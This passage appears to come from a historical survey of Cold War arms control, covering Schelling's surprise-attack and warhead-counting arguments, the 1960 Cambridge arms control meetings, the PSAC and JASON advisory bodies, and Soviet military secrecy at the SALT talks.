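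The threshold also explains why a country might want to limit its own weapons. Suppose the Soviet Union has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally and the United States a much smaller one. For the United States, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting 0.1. It will attack, the Soviet Union will expect this and attack too, and both will get 0. Now suppose American forces cannot attack by surprise, so an American attack is worth nothing. The United States will then prefer to wait, the Soviet Union will know this, and both will do better on average. Schelling concluded that a country in this position should visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared it to a business partner who buys the second padlock for a shared vault because the other partner cannot afford one.

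Schelling eventually found a way for rational fear to escalate between two countries, through warning systems that make mistakes. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and with the same equipment, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A country that feels threatened will require less evidence before it retaliates. This makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its opponent a reason to require less evidence too. Both end up with more sensitive systems than they would have chosen by agreement. But an agreement about sensitivity would be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot observe how long a government waits to be sure. They can more easily check what kinds of weapons it has built and where it has put them.

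The model includes no evidence of how often governments behave this way. It assumes that both sides know P and that each government acts as one person with a clear ranking of outcomes, though elsewhere in the book Schelling describes government decisions as depending partly on who happens to be in the room. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that Schelling and other strategists held a simplistic view of how surprise attacks and arms races had caused earlier wars. This is a serious objection to using the model to predict war, but a weaker objection to the case for limits, which requires only some chance that fear of attack could start a war neither side wanted.

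### Counting surviving missiles

In his next chapter, Schelling applied the argument to the forces themselves. He wanted both superpowers to have weapons that could survive an attack. He thought the US Navy should search as hard as it could for a way to detect submarines, while hoping that none existed.

He also found that large arsenals could be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. Against a large arsenal, an attacker would need so many extra missiles that it could hardly build them in secret.

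This protection depends on each missile carrying a single warhead. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys, on average, 700 of its victim's missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 300. Firing fewer does not help, because every ten missiles launched destroy only seven.

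With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can fire 667 missiles and deliver about 2,000 warheads, two for each silo. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving both, so about 90 of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 333. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to do the same damage, twice as many as its enemy has.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Warheads aimed at each silo | Victim's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left |
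|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 334 | 1 | 300 | 666 |
| 3 | 667 | 2 | 90 | 333 |

A missile defense further improves the attacker's position. Suppose it can shoot down 200 warheads. Against a full force of 3,000 warheads, it stops about 7 percent, which would save almost nobody. But the 90 missiles that survive a first strike carry only 270 warheads, and the defense stops 74 percent of those, letting 70 through. Striking first has this added advantage because the number of interceptors is fixed. A defense that stopped the same percentage of any attack would not favor the first strike in this way, though it would still reduce the damage from retaliation.

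These figures are averages and rest on assumptions that favor the attacker. They assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently and that the first explosion at a silo does not disturb the second warhead. If each warhead's true chance of destroying a silo were 0.5, a two-warhead attack would leave 250 missiles instead of 90. A flaw shared by all the warheads, such as a guidance error that appeared only on a real flight path, could leave far more. The attacker could not discover such a flaw beforehand because it could never rehearse the whole attack.

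The example also assumes that the victim doesn't launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. A government that expected to lose 910 missiles might launch them on warning, which would defeat the attack but make a false alarm catastrophic. The example leaves out bombers and submarines too, which could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed. Seventy warheads would still destroy a great many cities, so a sane leader might be deterred in every row of the table. The arithmetic shows which forces reward the side that shoots first, but not how large the reward would have to be to tempt a government to attack.

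### The Cambridge seminar and its books

In the late 1950s, newcomers to arms control had very little to read. Jerome Wiesner, in his foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, recalls that discussion groups around Boston had been meeting for two years and that the lack of published material held them back. Even the classified literature contained little about limiting weapons, so secrecy was not the main reason for the shortage. When the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the journal's publisher, proposed the special issue, the groups helped produce it.

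The journal's editor, Gerald Holton, thought nobody could have assembled such a collection a year earlier. He appointed a board led by Wiesner, with Donald Brennan, an MIT mathematician, as guest editor. Most of the authors discussed the drafts with about 40 other specialists at a closed conference at the Academy on May 20 and 21, 1960, and several rewrote their papers afterward. RAND's Wohlstetter, Rowen and Iklé took part, as did Paul Nitze, a former State Department official. The finished issue covered inspection, enforcement, China and public opinion, and had chapters by people with views as different as those of Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and the economist Kenneth Boulding. Holton had chosen authors who represented American points of view, partly because any treaty would have to satisfy the US Senate.

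A longer meeting, much like the ones Eisenhower's science advisers had asked for, followed that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Arms Control Wonk (2012) lists Schelling, Halperin, Brennan, Wiesner, Rowen and the physicist Hans Bethe among the participants. The Academy also published their seminar notes, rough calculations and short papers in a cheaply produced volume that few people have read.

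Two of the field's founding books came out of these meetings in 1961. Schelling and Halperin developed *Strategy and Arms Control* from the summer study's papers and discussions, and tried out the argument on a seminar of Harvard and MIT faculty. Brennan edited *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. Arms Control Wonk traces this book to the summer study too, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes it as the *Daedalus* issue in book form, and many of those essays were drafted before the summer began. A third book from the same year, Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, came from Britain.

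Private foundations paid for much of this. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, financed the *Daedalus* issue and its conference, and Holton credited the foundation's quick decision with saving the project. The Twentieth Century Fund published Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and arms control* (1961), and Harvard's Center for International Affairs is also listed in the library record. A Carnegie program at Caltech brought in visiting experts on defense and disarmament. Its organizer, the historian David Elliot, had attended the May conference.

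Foundation money let the group work on a question that no military service had asked, and publish the answers, but it did not make the members independent of the government. Wiesner wrote that nearly all the *Daedalus* authors had been closely involved in the US government's military or political work during the previous decade, which he presented as a qualification. Brennan worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which did air defense research for the military. Most of the group had learned what they knew about weapons through publicly funded work.

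### Cooperation without trust

Schelling's essay for the issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, is the clearest statement of the group's conclusions. Schelling argued that the superpowers had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage made war more likely even if both had it. They could act on this interest without trusting each other, just as ancient rulers who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass. He thought pretending to trust would get in the way, because it would keep negotiators from saying plainly what each side feared.

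He also argued that a lot of arms control already existed without treaties. American and Soviet bombers kept to certain patrol areas, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. Both had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement, because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Arrangements like these need simple limits that both sides can recognize. A ban on all tests is easier to maintain than a ban on tests above some size, since two governments acting separately are unlikely to settle on the same size limit.

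Schelling acknowledged that the approach would be hard to use. A reconnaissance satellite might reassure a country by giving it warning, or help its enemy find targets, and experts could change their minds within a year about which it would do. By the time negotiators had studied a single measure closely enough to judge it, they might have narrowed it so far that it clearly favored one side. These difficulties are a reason to keep experts at work between negotiations, but they also mean the public would have trouble checking the experts' advice.

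Another difficulty was that the United States used its nuclear weapons to protect allies as well as itself. If both sides' forces were safe from attack, starting an all-out war over Europe would be suicidal for the United States, and Moscow might not believe a threat to do so. Schelling replied that limited retaliation would become more believable, because the Soviet Union would be less likely to mistake a small strike for the start of a large one. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* identifies a contradiction here, since Schelling wanted both to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to use that risk in bargaining. The criticism is fair, because protecting missiles from attack removes one reason to start a war but does not settle how far a government should go in threatening one.

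### The case for disarmament

Many people concerned about nuclear war thought the arms controllers were giving up too much. As Schelling summarizes their case, weapons tempt governments to use them, military spending gives influence to people who favor more of it, and governments that act on distrust create more distrust. History seemed to support them, and Wiesner, who did not favor unilateral disarmament, conceded that major wars had kept recurring and had become more destructive each time. The *Daedalus* board included "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, among the issue's 20 essays.

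Schelling shared the other arms controllers' worry about sudden rearmament, and added that an arms race might be more violent if it started from low levels, where a small lead counts for more. He suggested that Sputnik had not caused more alarm because the American arsenal was so large that no single Soviet achievement could outweigh it. He also accused his opponents of a double standard, arguing that if governments were wise enough to disarm completely and stay disarmed, they might also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them. Halperin made a similar comparison in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961). He said that forces that could survive an attack and did not have to react quickly were probably a "safer defense against war" than total disarmament.

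The reply is strong against a plan to abolish weapons quickly and without inspection, but weaker against the worry that deterrence has to work every year. Schelling's own model gives each side some chance of attacking by mistake, and a 1 percent chance of war each year would add up to about 40 percent over 50 years. Better-protected missiles might lower the yearly chance but would not bring it to zero. Schelling admitted that stable deterrence was a poor second best to a peaceful, disarmed world, but defended it as an improvement on what existed.

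Wilson argues on political grounds, in the Harvard Gazette, that the science advisers "wore a progressive face" while protecting existing institutions and closing off more radical change. The *Daedalus* issue partly supports him, since its contributors were mostly insiders and its editors had looked for proposals that Washington could accept. But the editors did print Fromm, and a more radical program would still have needed the consent of the Soviet government, which had just refused to let inspectors near its military sites.

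## Scientists with security clearances: PSAC and JASON

In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, who had taken part in the Cambridge arms control meetings, became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser and chair of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Most PSAC members kept their university jobs and came to Washington part-time to work on secret technical questions. In 1960 another group of professors, who called themselves JASON, had started doing similar work for the Pentagon, mostly during their summer vacations. President Richard Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973, but JASON still advises the government, although the Pentagon tried to drop it in 2019.

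### PSAC's place in the White House

The government set up a science advisory committee in 1951 but placed it in the Office of Defense Mobilization, a step away from the president. After Sputnik, Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and made James Killian, the president of MIT, his science adviser. Many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind in missiles, and Eisenhower acted partly to show them that capable people were in charge.

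Killian and George Kistiakowsky, who replaced him in 1959, could see Eisenhower directly. Both routinely attended meetings of the National Security Council, where the president discussed defense and foreign policy with senior officials. Wiesner then chaired the committee until 1964, according to the American Institute of Physics' *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*.

PSAC was small, but its members supervised panels that brought in several hundred other scientists. A full-time staff of about a dozen supported them and became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explain in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that the main purpose of this advisory system was to give the president and the Budget Bureau a check on the "sometimes self-serving" recommendations of government agencies. The agency that wanted a new weapon usually knew the most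 about it, so a president who heard only from that agency's experts could not easily tell whether a project would work. PSAC could send physicists with the same clearances to look at the same data.

PSAC could also act quickly. In January 1958 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos wrote a report on the military use of electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field. A secret memo by the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) records that, at the committee's suggestion, scientists met at the University of California Radiation Laboratory a month later and spent 12 days working on the theory. Arranging this did not require negotiating a new contract or finding out who was qualified.

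PSAC used the same access for arms control. Kistiakowsky's report to Eisenhower on the failed surprise attack conference and the committee's proposal for a permanent research staff reached the top of the government within months. The committee did not always get results. It supported Eisenhower's wish for a complete ban on nuclear tests, but he left office without one.

### Why Nixon abolished PSAC

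Civilian scientists were losing influence well before Nixon took office. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* gives two reasons. Politicians became less willing to let technical limits restrict their policies, and the military services and defense agencies hired their own experts, who learned systems analysis. That method, developed at RAND, was now common inside the Pentagon, so a president's outside scientists had less of an advantage when they questioned a weapons program.

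The break with Nixon came over two programs. In early 1969 he asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a missile defense system, and some current and former PSAC members and consultants publicly opposed it. Others had criticized government plans for a supersonic airliner. They spoke as private citizens, though Guyford Stever writes in *In War and Peace* (2002) that this was only ostensibly so. Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation and inherited some of PSAC's work, calls these public challenges an immediate reason for PSAC's abolition, though not necessarily the only one.

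The airliner also caused a dispute over who owned the scientists' advice. The physicist Richard Garwin led a review of the program at Nixon's request, and Representative Henry Reuss wanted to know what it had found. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that the report would not be released and that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that it was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel conclude that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Reuss about the report's contents.

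Both sides had a reasonable complaint. A president will not share doubts and secrets with advisers who may later testify against him, and the public listened to these scientists partly because the White House had chosen them. But if advisers must stay silent, a president can ignore their criticism and still tell Congress that leading scientists have reviewed his program. PSAC had no rule that solved this problem, and it had worked under Eisenhower largely because he and his advisers wanted similar things.

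On January 26, 1973, the White House announced that it would disband PSAC, close the Office of Science and Technology and eliminate the post of science adviser. According to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*, Stever would take over some of the adviser's duties while still running his agency. This was a poor substitute, since an agency head with his own budget to defend is badly placed to check other agencies. By August 1974 the National Academy of Sciences was asking President Gerald Ford's staff for a better arrangement.

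### How physicists founded JASON

JASON came out of Project 137, a summer project that introduced younger physicists to military problems. Three Princeton professors, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, started it in 1958. Wheeler then tried to set up a full-time organization for military research, but few physicists wanted to join. Three of the project's participants, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, proposed an arrangement that would let professors keep their jobs, according to Physics Today's review of *The Jasons*, Ann Finkbeiner's history of the group.

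About 20 physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON in January 1960, according to Finkbeiner's Nature article *JASON past present and future*. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, named it after the hero of the Greek myth, and the name is not an acronym. The Pentagon funded JASON, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that worked for the Pentagon, administered it.

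Much of what historians know about these years comes from the members themselves. The institute's papers on Project 137 and JASON's beginnings were thrown out, a former employee told an interviewer for the American Institute of Physics. Finkbeiner relied heavily on interviews for her book *The Jasons*, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Secret History of the JASONs* (2006) recommends. Members who enjoyed belonging to their group may remember it as more independent than it was.

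### From a sponsor's question to a report

Government agencies, known as sponsors, present problems to JASON, and the members decide which ones to take. Those who take a problem hear classified briefings from the people working on it, then spend about six weeks together in the summer and produce a report for the sponsor. Fourmilab's review of Finkbeiner's book contrasts this with panels that meet at the Pentagon for a day or two and draft a summary. JASON's members do original calculations and sometimes invent things. They have worked on missile defense, on detecting nuclear tests and, in the 1960s, on the war in Vietnam.

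Professors need a lot of help to do secret work each summer and return to teaching in September. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, now manages JASON. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the contractor organizes four meetings a year, maintains rooms secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, manages members' clearances and helps with the reports.

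JASON's studies of plutonium show how the process works. Every American nuclear weapon contains a plutonium core called a pit. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, so the government needs to know when it will have to replace the pits. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. A Senate committee later asked for a new assessment, but the question was too broad for one summer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons, told Congress it had agreed with JASON and the committee's staff to split the work into a short letter from JASON in 2019 and a fuller assessment later.

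The two-page letter urged the government to restart pit production "expeditiously". According to Xiaodon Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026), NNSA used it to help justify its production plans. Congress then commissioned a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. It found that researchers had seen some effects of aging since 2010, but none that cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. The unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), also warned against relying on statistical analyses of old data without rigorous outside review, because the original tests were not designed to detect aging.

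NNSA controlled who could read this. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported in July in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) that when it requested the unclassified summary, NNSA sent a copy with all the text blacked out. NNSA released the summary on August 7 but still withheld the full report.

Critics have since used JASON's summary against the production program. Dylan Spaulding and Curtis Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting safety corners to fix a problem that, according to the article's summary, elite scientists say doesn't exist. This goes further than JASON's study, which undercuts the claim that aging makes new pits urgent but also recommends building the capacity to produce them in case problems appear later. Readers could compare the article with the study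 only because NNSA eventually agreed to release JASON's summary.

### How independent JASON is

JASON's leaders are self-appointed, and only they can invite new members. Members can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to go. On most defense advisory boards, by contrast, the sponsor helps pick the members, who usually leave after a few years. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) argues that self-selection protects JASON from officials who want to appoint political allies, as the Trump administration had recently done on the Defense Business Board.

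This protects the members' judgment, but the sponsor still chooses the questions and supplies much of the evidence. The plutonium study, for example, drew on information from the same NNSA laboratories whose research it was assessing. A group that chooses its own successors may also keep choosing people who think alike, and outsiders have trouble noticing this when its membership is unpublicized and its meetings are closed.

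The government spent an average of $6.6 million a year on JASON from 2014 to 2020, according to Robert Levinson in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*. That is very little by Pentagon standards. The members all have other jobs, so none of them has to please a sponsor to make a living. But the group needs sponsors to provide briefings, secure rooms and questions to answer.

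PSAC had the opposite strengths and weaknesses in several respects.

| | PSAC | JASON |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Advised the president, whom its chair could see directly | Reports to the agency that ordered the study |
| Choice of questions | Could raise subjects itself | Chooses among questions that sponsors bring |
| Publication | The White House decided | The sponsor decides, and most reports are classified or restricted |
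| Dismissal | The president could abolish it | A sponsor can withdraw, but another can take its place |

PSAC could tell a president that a whole program was a mistake, which JASON seldom gets the chance to do. But the president was PSAC's only client, so it had no one else to advise when he lost patience with it. Some scientists served in both groups. Garwin, who wrote the airliner report that Nixon kept secret, later chaired JASON, and Finn Aaserud's *Interview of Val Fitch* (1986) covers the physicist's experience of both.

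### The Pentagon's attempt to drop JASON

On March 28, 2019, the Pentagon told MITRE that it was canceling plans for a new JASON contract. In *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, Sharon Hilton (2019) explained that the research and engineering office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, so a contract for several did not make economic sense. According to *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019), a spokesperson gave the same reason and said the department would use one-off contracts in future.

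The explanation is hard to accept in full. Other agencies also ordered studies through the Pentagon's contract, so the Pentagon's needs were not the only ones that mattered. The letter also ended the separate order that paid for JASON's management, and without staff to arrange meetings and clearances, the group would probably have fallen apart. The Federation of American Scientists says Mike Griffin, the under secretary in charge of the office, abruptly refused to renew the sponsorship. Whatever the motive, hiring experts one study at a time would have brought back the temporary teams that PSAC complained about after the surprise attack conference.

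JASON survived because it had another client. Representative Jim Cooper raised the cancellation at a hearing, and on April 25 NNSA announced that it would take over temporarily, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). In June NNSA gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

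Congress then wrote JASON into that year's defense law. Congress's *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) says the Pentagon's new arrangement should cover multiple studies and be open to other agencies. The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. In February 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract worth up to $47 million, according to the contract database HigherGov.

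### JASON in 2025 and 2026

Under the second Trump administration, agencies began closing scientific advisory committees that no law required them to keep, following an executive order in February 2025, as Lindsay McKenzie and Jacob Taylor (2025) reported in *FYI science policy briefs*. In January 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as a way to get faster answers.

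JASON has so far done better. MITRE's 2025 accounts show $9.0 million in spending from the Pentagon's JASON office, well above the earlier average (ProcurementExpress, *Audit 398758*, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon raised the contract's limit (GovContractFinder, *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program*, 2026). It also ordered up to $7.0 million of support for the year to February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). The group now has about 70 members.

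JASON's future still depends on contracts. The 2021 agreement was due to expire on August 27, 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage the program afterward, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centers, because it wanted a manager without conflicts of interest. JASON also has some support in Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*, NNSA must seek another JASON assessment of plutonium aging by 2030, though it does not have to publish the results.

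## Soviet arms control expertise and why it differed

PSAC and JASON depended on a government that was willing to show military secrets to professors. The Soviet Union also had first-rate weapons scientists, and George Kistiakowsky left the 1958 surprise attack conference convinced that it had a strong permanent group working on disarmament. But the Soviet military told civilians very little about its weapons and plans, including the diplomats who had to negotiate limits on those weapons. When SALT began in 1969, some Soviet diplomats probably knew less about Soviet missiles than the American negotiators did.

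### Who knew about the weapons

The General Staff drew up Soviet war plans and kept them secret from almost everyone else. Its Main Operational Directorate was responsible for nuclear planning, and CNA (2024), an American research organization, still considers it the center of Russian expertise on the subject.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than 20 years, told a conference of former officials that he and his colleagues got all their knowledge of nuclear war from American sources, and that he never heard what Soviet military doctrine was, except that it was defensive (Savranskaya and Welch 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). On the conference's second day, according to a transcript at the National Security Archive, he recalled watching a colleague explain to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko how a missile could fly without a propeller. Although Dobrynin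 had graduated from an aviation institute, his telegrams to Moscow called one Soviet bomber by its Western name, Backfire, because he didn't know the Russian one. He once asked Gromyko whether the negotiators could visit an airfield or factory to see the bombers they were discussing, but secrecy made this impossible.

Dobrynin told these stories to an amused audience and admitted at one point that he was exaggerating. Most of them concern the later 1970s, but the Foreign Ministry probably knew no more in 1969, when it had not yet negotiated limits on these weapons. The main groups involved in Soviet nuclear policy compare roughly as follows.

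| Group | What its members knew | Part in SALT |
|---|---|---|
| General Staff and Defense Ministry | Weapons, numbers and war plans | Worked out most Soviet positions |
| Defense industry and weapons scientists | The weapons they designed and built | Helped prepare positions and sent delegates |
| KGB, the security service | Nearly everything, according to Dobrynin | Helped prepare positions and joined the negotiating team |
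| Foreign Ministry | Little beyond what a negotiation required | Led the delegation |
| Academy of Sciences institutes | Mainly published material, much of it American | Gave informal advice |

### Why there was no Soviet RAND

RAND could do its work because the US Air Force gave civilians secret data and tolerated their criticism. Dobrynin said that in Moscow nobody tried to teach even the Foreign Ministry about military matters. An officer who was a friend might explain something to him, then ask him not to say who had told him. General Royal Allison represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at SALT. In an interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, he said he thought a Soviet officer who discussed such subjects with an American before the talks would have been committing something close to treason.

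Raymond Garthoff's career would have been very hard to repeat in the Soviet Union. In his oral history for ADST, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), he recalls joining RAND in 1950, before he had written his doctoral dissertation. RAND gave him access to top secret material, and his first large project there, on Soviet military doctrine, became both his dissertation and a book. He lectured on the subject at American war colleges, drafted intelligence estimates for the CIA and worked on arms control at the State Department. By 1969, when he became executive secretary of the American SALT delegation, he had been studying Soviet strategy for almost 20 years and may well have known more about it than many of the Soviet diplomats he met.

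The Soviet government trusted civilian scientists to design its most secret weapons, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. Money and organization probably mattered too. The Soviet Union had no private foundations, like the one that helped RAND become independent of Douglas Aircraft. Its General Staff ranked above the separate services, while the US Air Force was competing with the Navy and had a reason to pay for studies that might help its case.

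Soviet civilians could at least read what the Americans published. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, complained to the Boston broadcaster WGBH that budget hearings and trade magazines described American weapons in great detail, while the Soviet Union published nothing that it did not want Americans to see. RAND also published what it could on strategy. This openness lends some support to Adler's claim that American ideas about arms control spread to the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats had few other ideas to work with, because their own military would not discuss the subject. But Soviet readers still needed Soviet data to test American arguments against Soviet forces.

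### The institutes and the scientists

Two institutes of the Soviet Academy of Sciences most resembled the American university centers. The Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), which the Academy re-established in 1956, studied foreign economies and world politics. In 1967 Georgy Arbatov founded a second institute to study the United States, and it began publishing a monthly journal in 1970. Arbatov advised five Soviet leaders, so his institute's opinions could reach them without passing through the Defense Ministry.

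The institutes had more to offer on American politics than on Soviet forces. Even the ambassador to Washington could not get basic facts about Soviet bombers, so a scholar at the Academy had little hope of getting them. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Sergei Blagovolin (military data)* (1992), the analyst Sergei Blagovolin recalls a small circle that tried to work out for itself which military threats were real and which were fairy tales. The circle began only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which he thought was still too early for its ideas to have much effect. Arbatov's son Alexei, who became one of the best-known Russian civilian experts on arms control and headed a security center at IMEMO, was 21 when the two countries signed SALT I.

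Arbatov's personal influence is harder to measure, partly because his status was never clear. Dobrynin compared him with Averell Harriman, an American elder statesman who carried messages to Moscow before Jimmy Carter took office. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met to discuss what Harriman had said. Arbatov said he was acting on his own. Such a person can explain one government to the other, but neither government can be sure that he speaks for anyone else.

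Leading weapons scientists met the country's leaders through their work and could tell them what a weapon would do, which partly made up for what the civilian institutes lacked. This access did not give them a say in policy. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed Khrushchev a note arguing against new nuclear tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of everyone present, and the tests resumed that September. Some scientists also met Americans at Pugwash and similar conferences, where they heard arguments that the General Staff had no reason to pass on.

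A much later episode shows the same limit. In December 1989, at the US government's invitation, eight leading Soviet scientists visited two American laboratories that were working on missile defense. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Yuri Nazarkin (2021) writes that he went with them to repeat the official Soviet position. At Los Alamos, the head of one project devoted most of his welcoming speech to Professor V. Teplyakov, a member of the group whose published research was the basis of the project. The scientists were fascinated by what they saw, but Nazarkin says the visit had no effect on Soviet policy.

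### How the ministries prepared for SALT

In January 1964 William Foster, by then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested to Dobrynin over lunch that both countries give up large missile defenses. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow, and Nazarkin writes that it regarded defense as moral and offense as immoral at the time. He says the American argument eventually reached Soviet leaders, who agreed to discuss defensive and offensive weapons together.

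In 1969 the Politburo set up a commission, called the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations. It brought together the heads of the Defense Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the defense industry under a senior party official. A working group of less senior officials from the same bodies, called the Five, prepared the details. Savel'yev and Detinov worked in this system from 1969 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and they draw on that experience in *The Big Five* (1995).

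CNA treats this arrangement as a model of how government departments should work together on arms control. Dobrynin, who later sat in on such discussions, agreed that the Five did "a great service", but he remembered the military dominating because it had all the facts. He asked what he could have told General Nikolai Detinov, Savel'yev's coauthor, about which missiles to ban or how many of one kind should count as equal to another. According to CNA, the Russian military's power over arms control today also depends partly on whether it can keep information from civilian officials.

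As a result, the Soviets negotiated cautiously. Moscow often instructed Dobrynin to state the Soviet position and not to compromise, without explaining what it really wanted. He sometimes questioned the Americans to find out what was going on. Smith recalls that in the early sessions Soviet negotiators usually reacted to American proposals instead of making their own. Dobrynin exaggerated when he claimed that they never gave a figure for Soviet nuclear forces and always waited for the Americans to supply one. Smith remembers them claiming more missile submarines under construction than American intelligence had counted.

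The Soviet delegation had plenty of technical knowledge. Many of its members were officers and defense-industry officials, and one delegate, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a member of the Academy of Sciences and an expert on radio and radar. Dobrynin thought the officers, diplomats and KGB men worked well together abroad, though not at home.

### What General Ogarkov is supposed to have said

*Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1974), contains the best-known story about Soviet secrecy at SALT. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, although the SS-9 was enormous and the Minuteman fairly small. Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov later urged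 an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet weapons in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues."

Graham Allison was not a delegate. He probably found the story in *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks, from which he also took part of his title. People who were at the talks support parts of the story. When an interviewer asked Smith whether the Soviet military disliked how much their civilians were learning from the talks, Smith said they did. But the example he remembered was a discussion of how many missile submarines the Soviet Union had, and he described the officers' discomfort without attributing any remark to Ogarkov.

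Garthoff's recollections fit what the story implies about Semenov. Smith wanted to explore ideas with Semenov informally, but Semenov preferred to have two of his aides meet Garthoff. Garthoff thought this kept Semenov away from subjects he did not know well. The arrangement also let Moscow disown anything the aides said, so Semenov's lack of expertise was not the only reason for it.

General Allison remembered another case of the same secrecy. A young American captain asked a Soviet officer what his country called its missiles, and the officer said they had no names. When the captain asked how the officer's friends knew which missile he meant, the officer looked up at the sky and said, "They know."

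This secrecy about names may excuse Semenov's mistake. "SS-9" was a Western label, and a Soviet diplomat who knew his own country's missiles only by foreign labels could easily mix them up. The military did not shut out every civilian. Georgy Kornienko of the Foreign Ministry belonged to the Five, although Dobrynin thought Kornienko knew only a little more than his colleagues. Ogarkov's exact words are best treated as hearsay, but the military did habitually keep information from civilian officials.

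### Whether the imbalance delayed agreement

Dobrynin said at the 1994 conference that the two countries could have settled many issues on the spot if each had known from the start that the other did not intend to strike first. Harold Brown, a SALT delegate who became secretary of defense, replied that he had worried less about an attack out of the blue than about a crisis in Europe in which a Soviet military planner might persuade political leaders that they would be better off striking first. Brown found this hard to imagine but thought he had to consider it. The danger he described came from the vulnerability of the weapons, so franker talk about intentions would not have removed it.

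The first session of SALT went slowly. General Allison recalled that the two sides had to build a shared vocabulary. Soviet delegates told Smith afterward that they had not fully prepared because they had doubted the Americans were serious, and they promised to do more homework before the next meeting.

The longer delays had other causes. Smith thought an agreement had little chance while the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles, as it still was when Foster approached Dobrynin in 1964. By August 1968 the Americans had settled their positions and expected talks to open on September 30. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the day before the two governments were to announce the meeting, and more than a year passed before the talks began. During the talks, the White House negotiated secretly with Dobrynin and did not tell its own experts. Those secret negotiations produced a bargain in May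 1971 that Smith said the delegations could have had the previous October.

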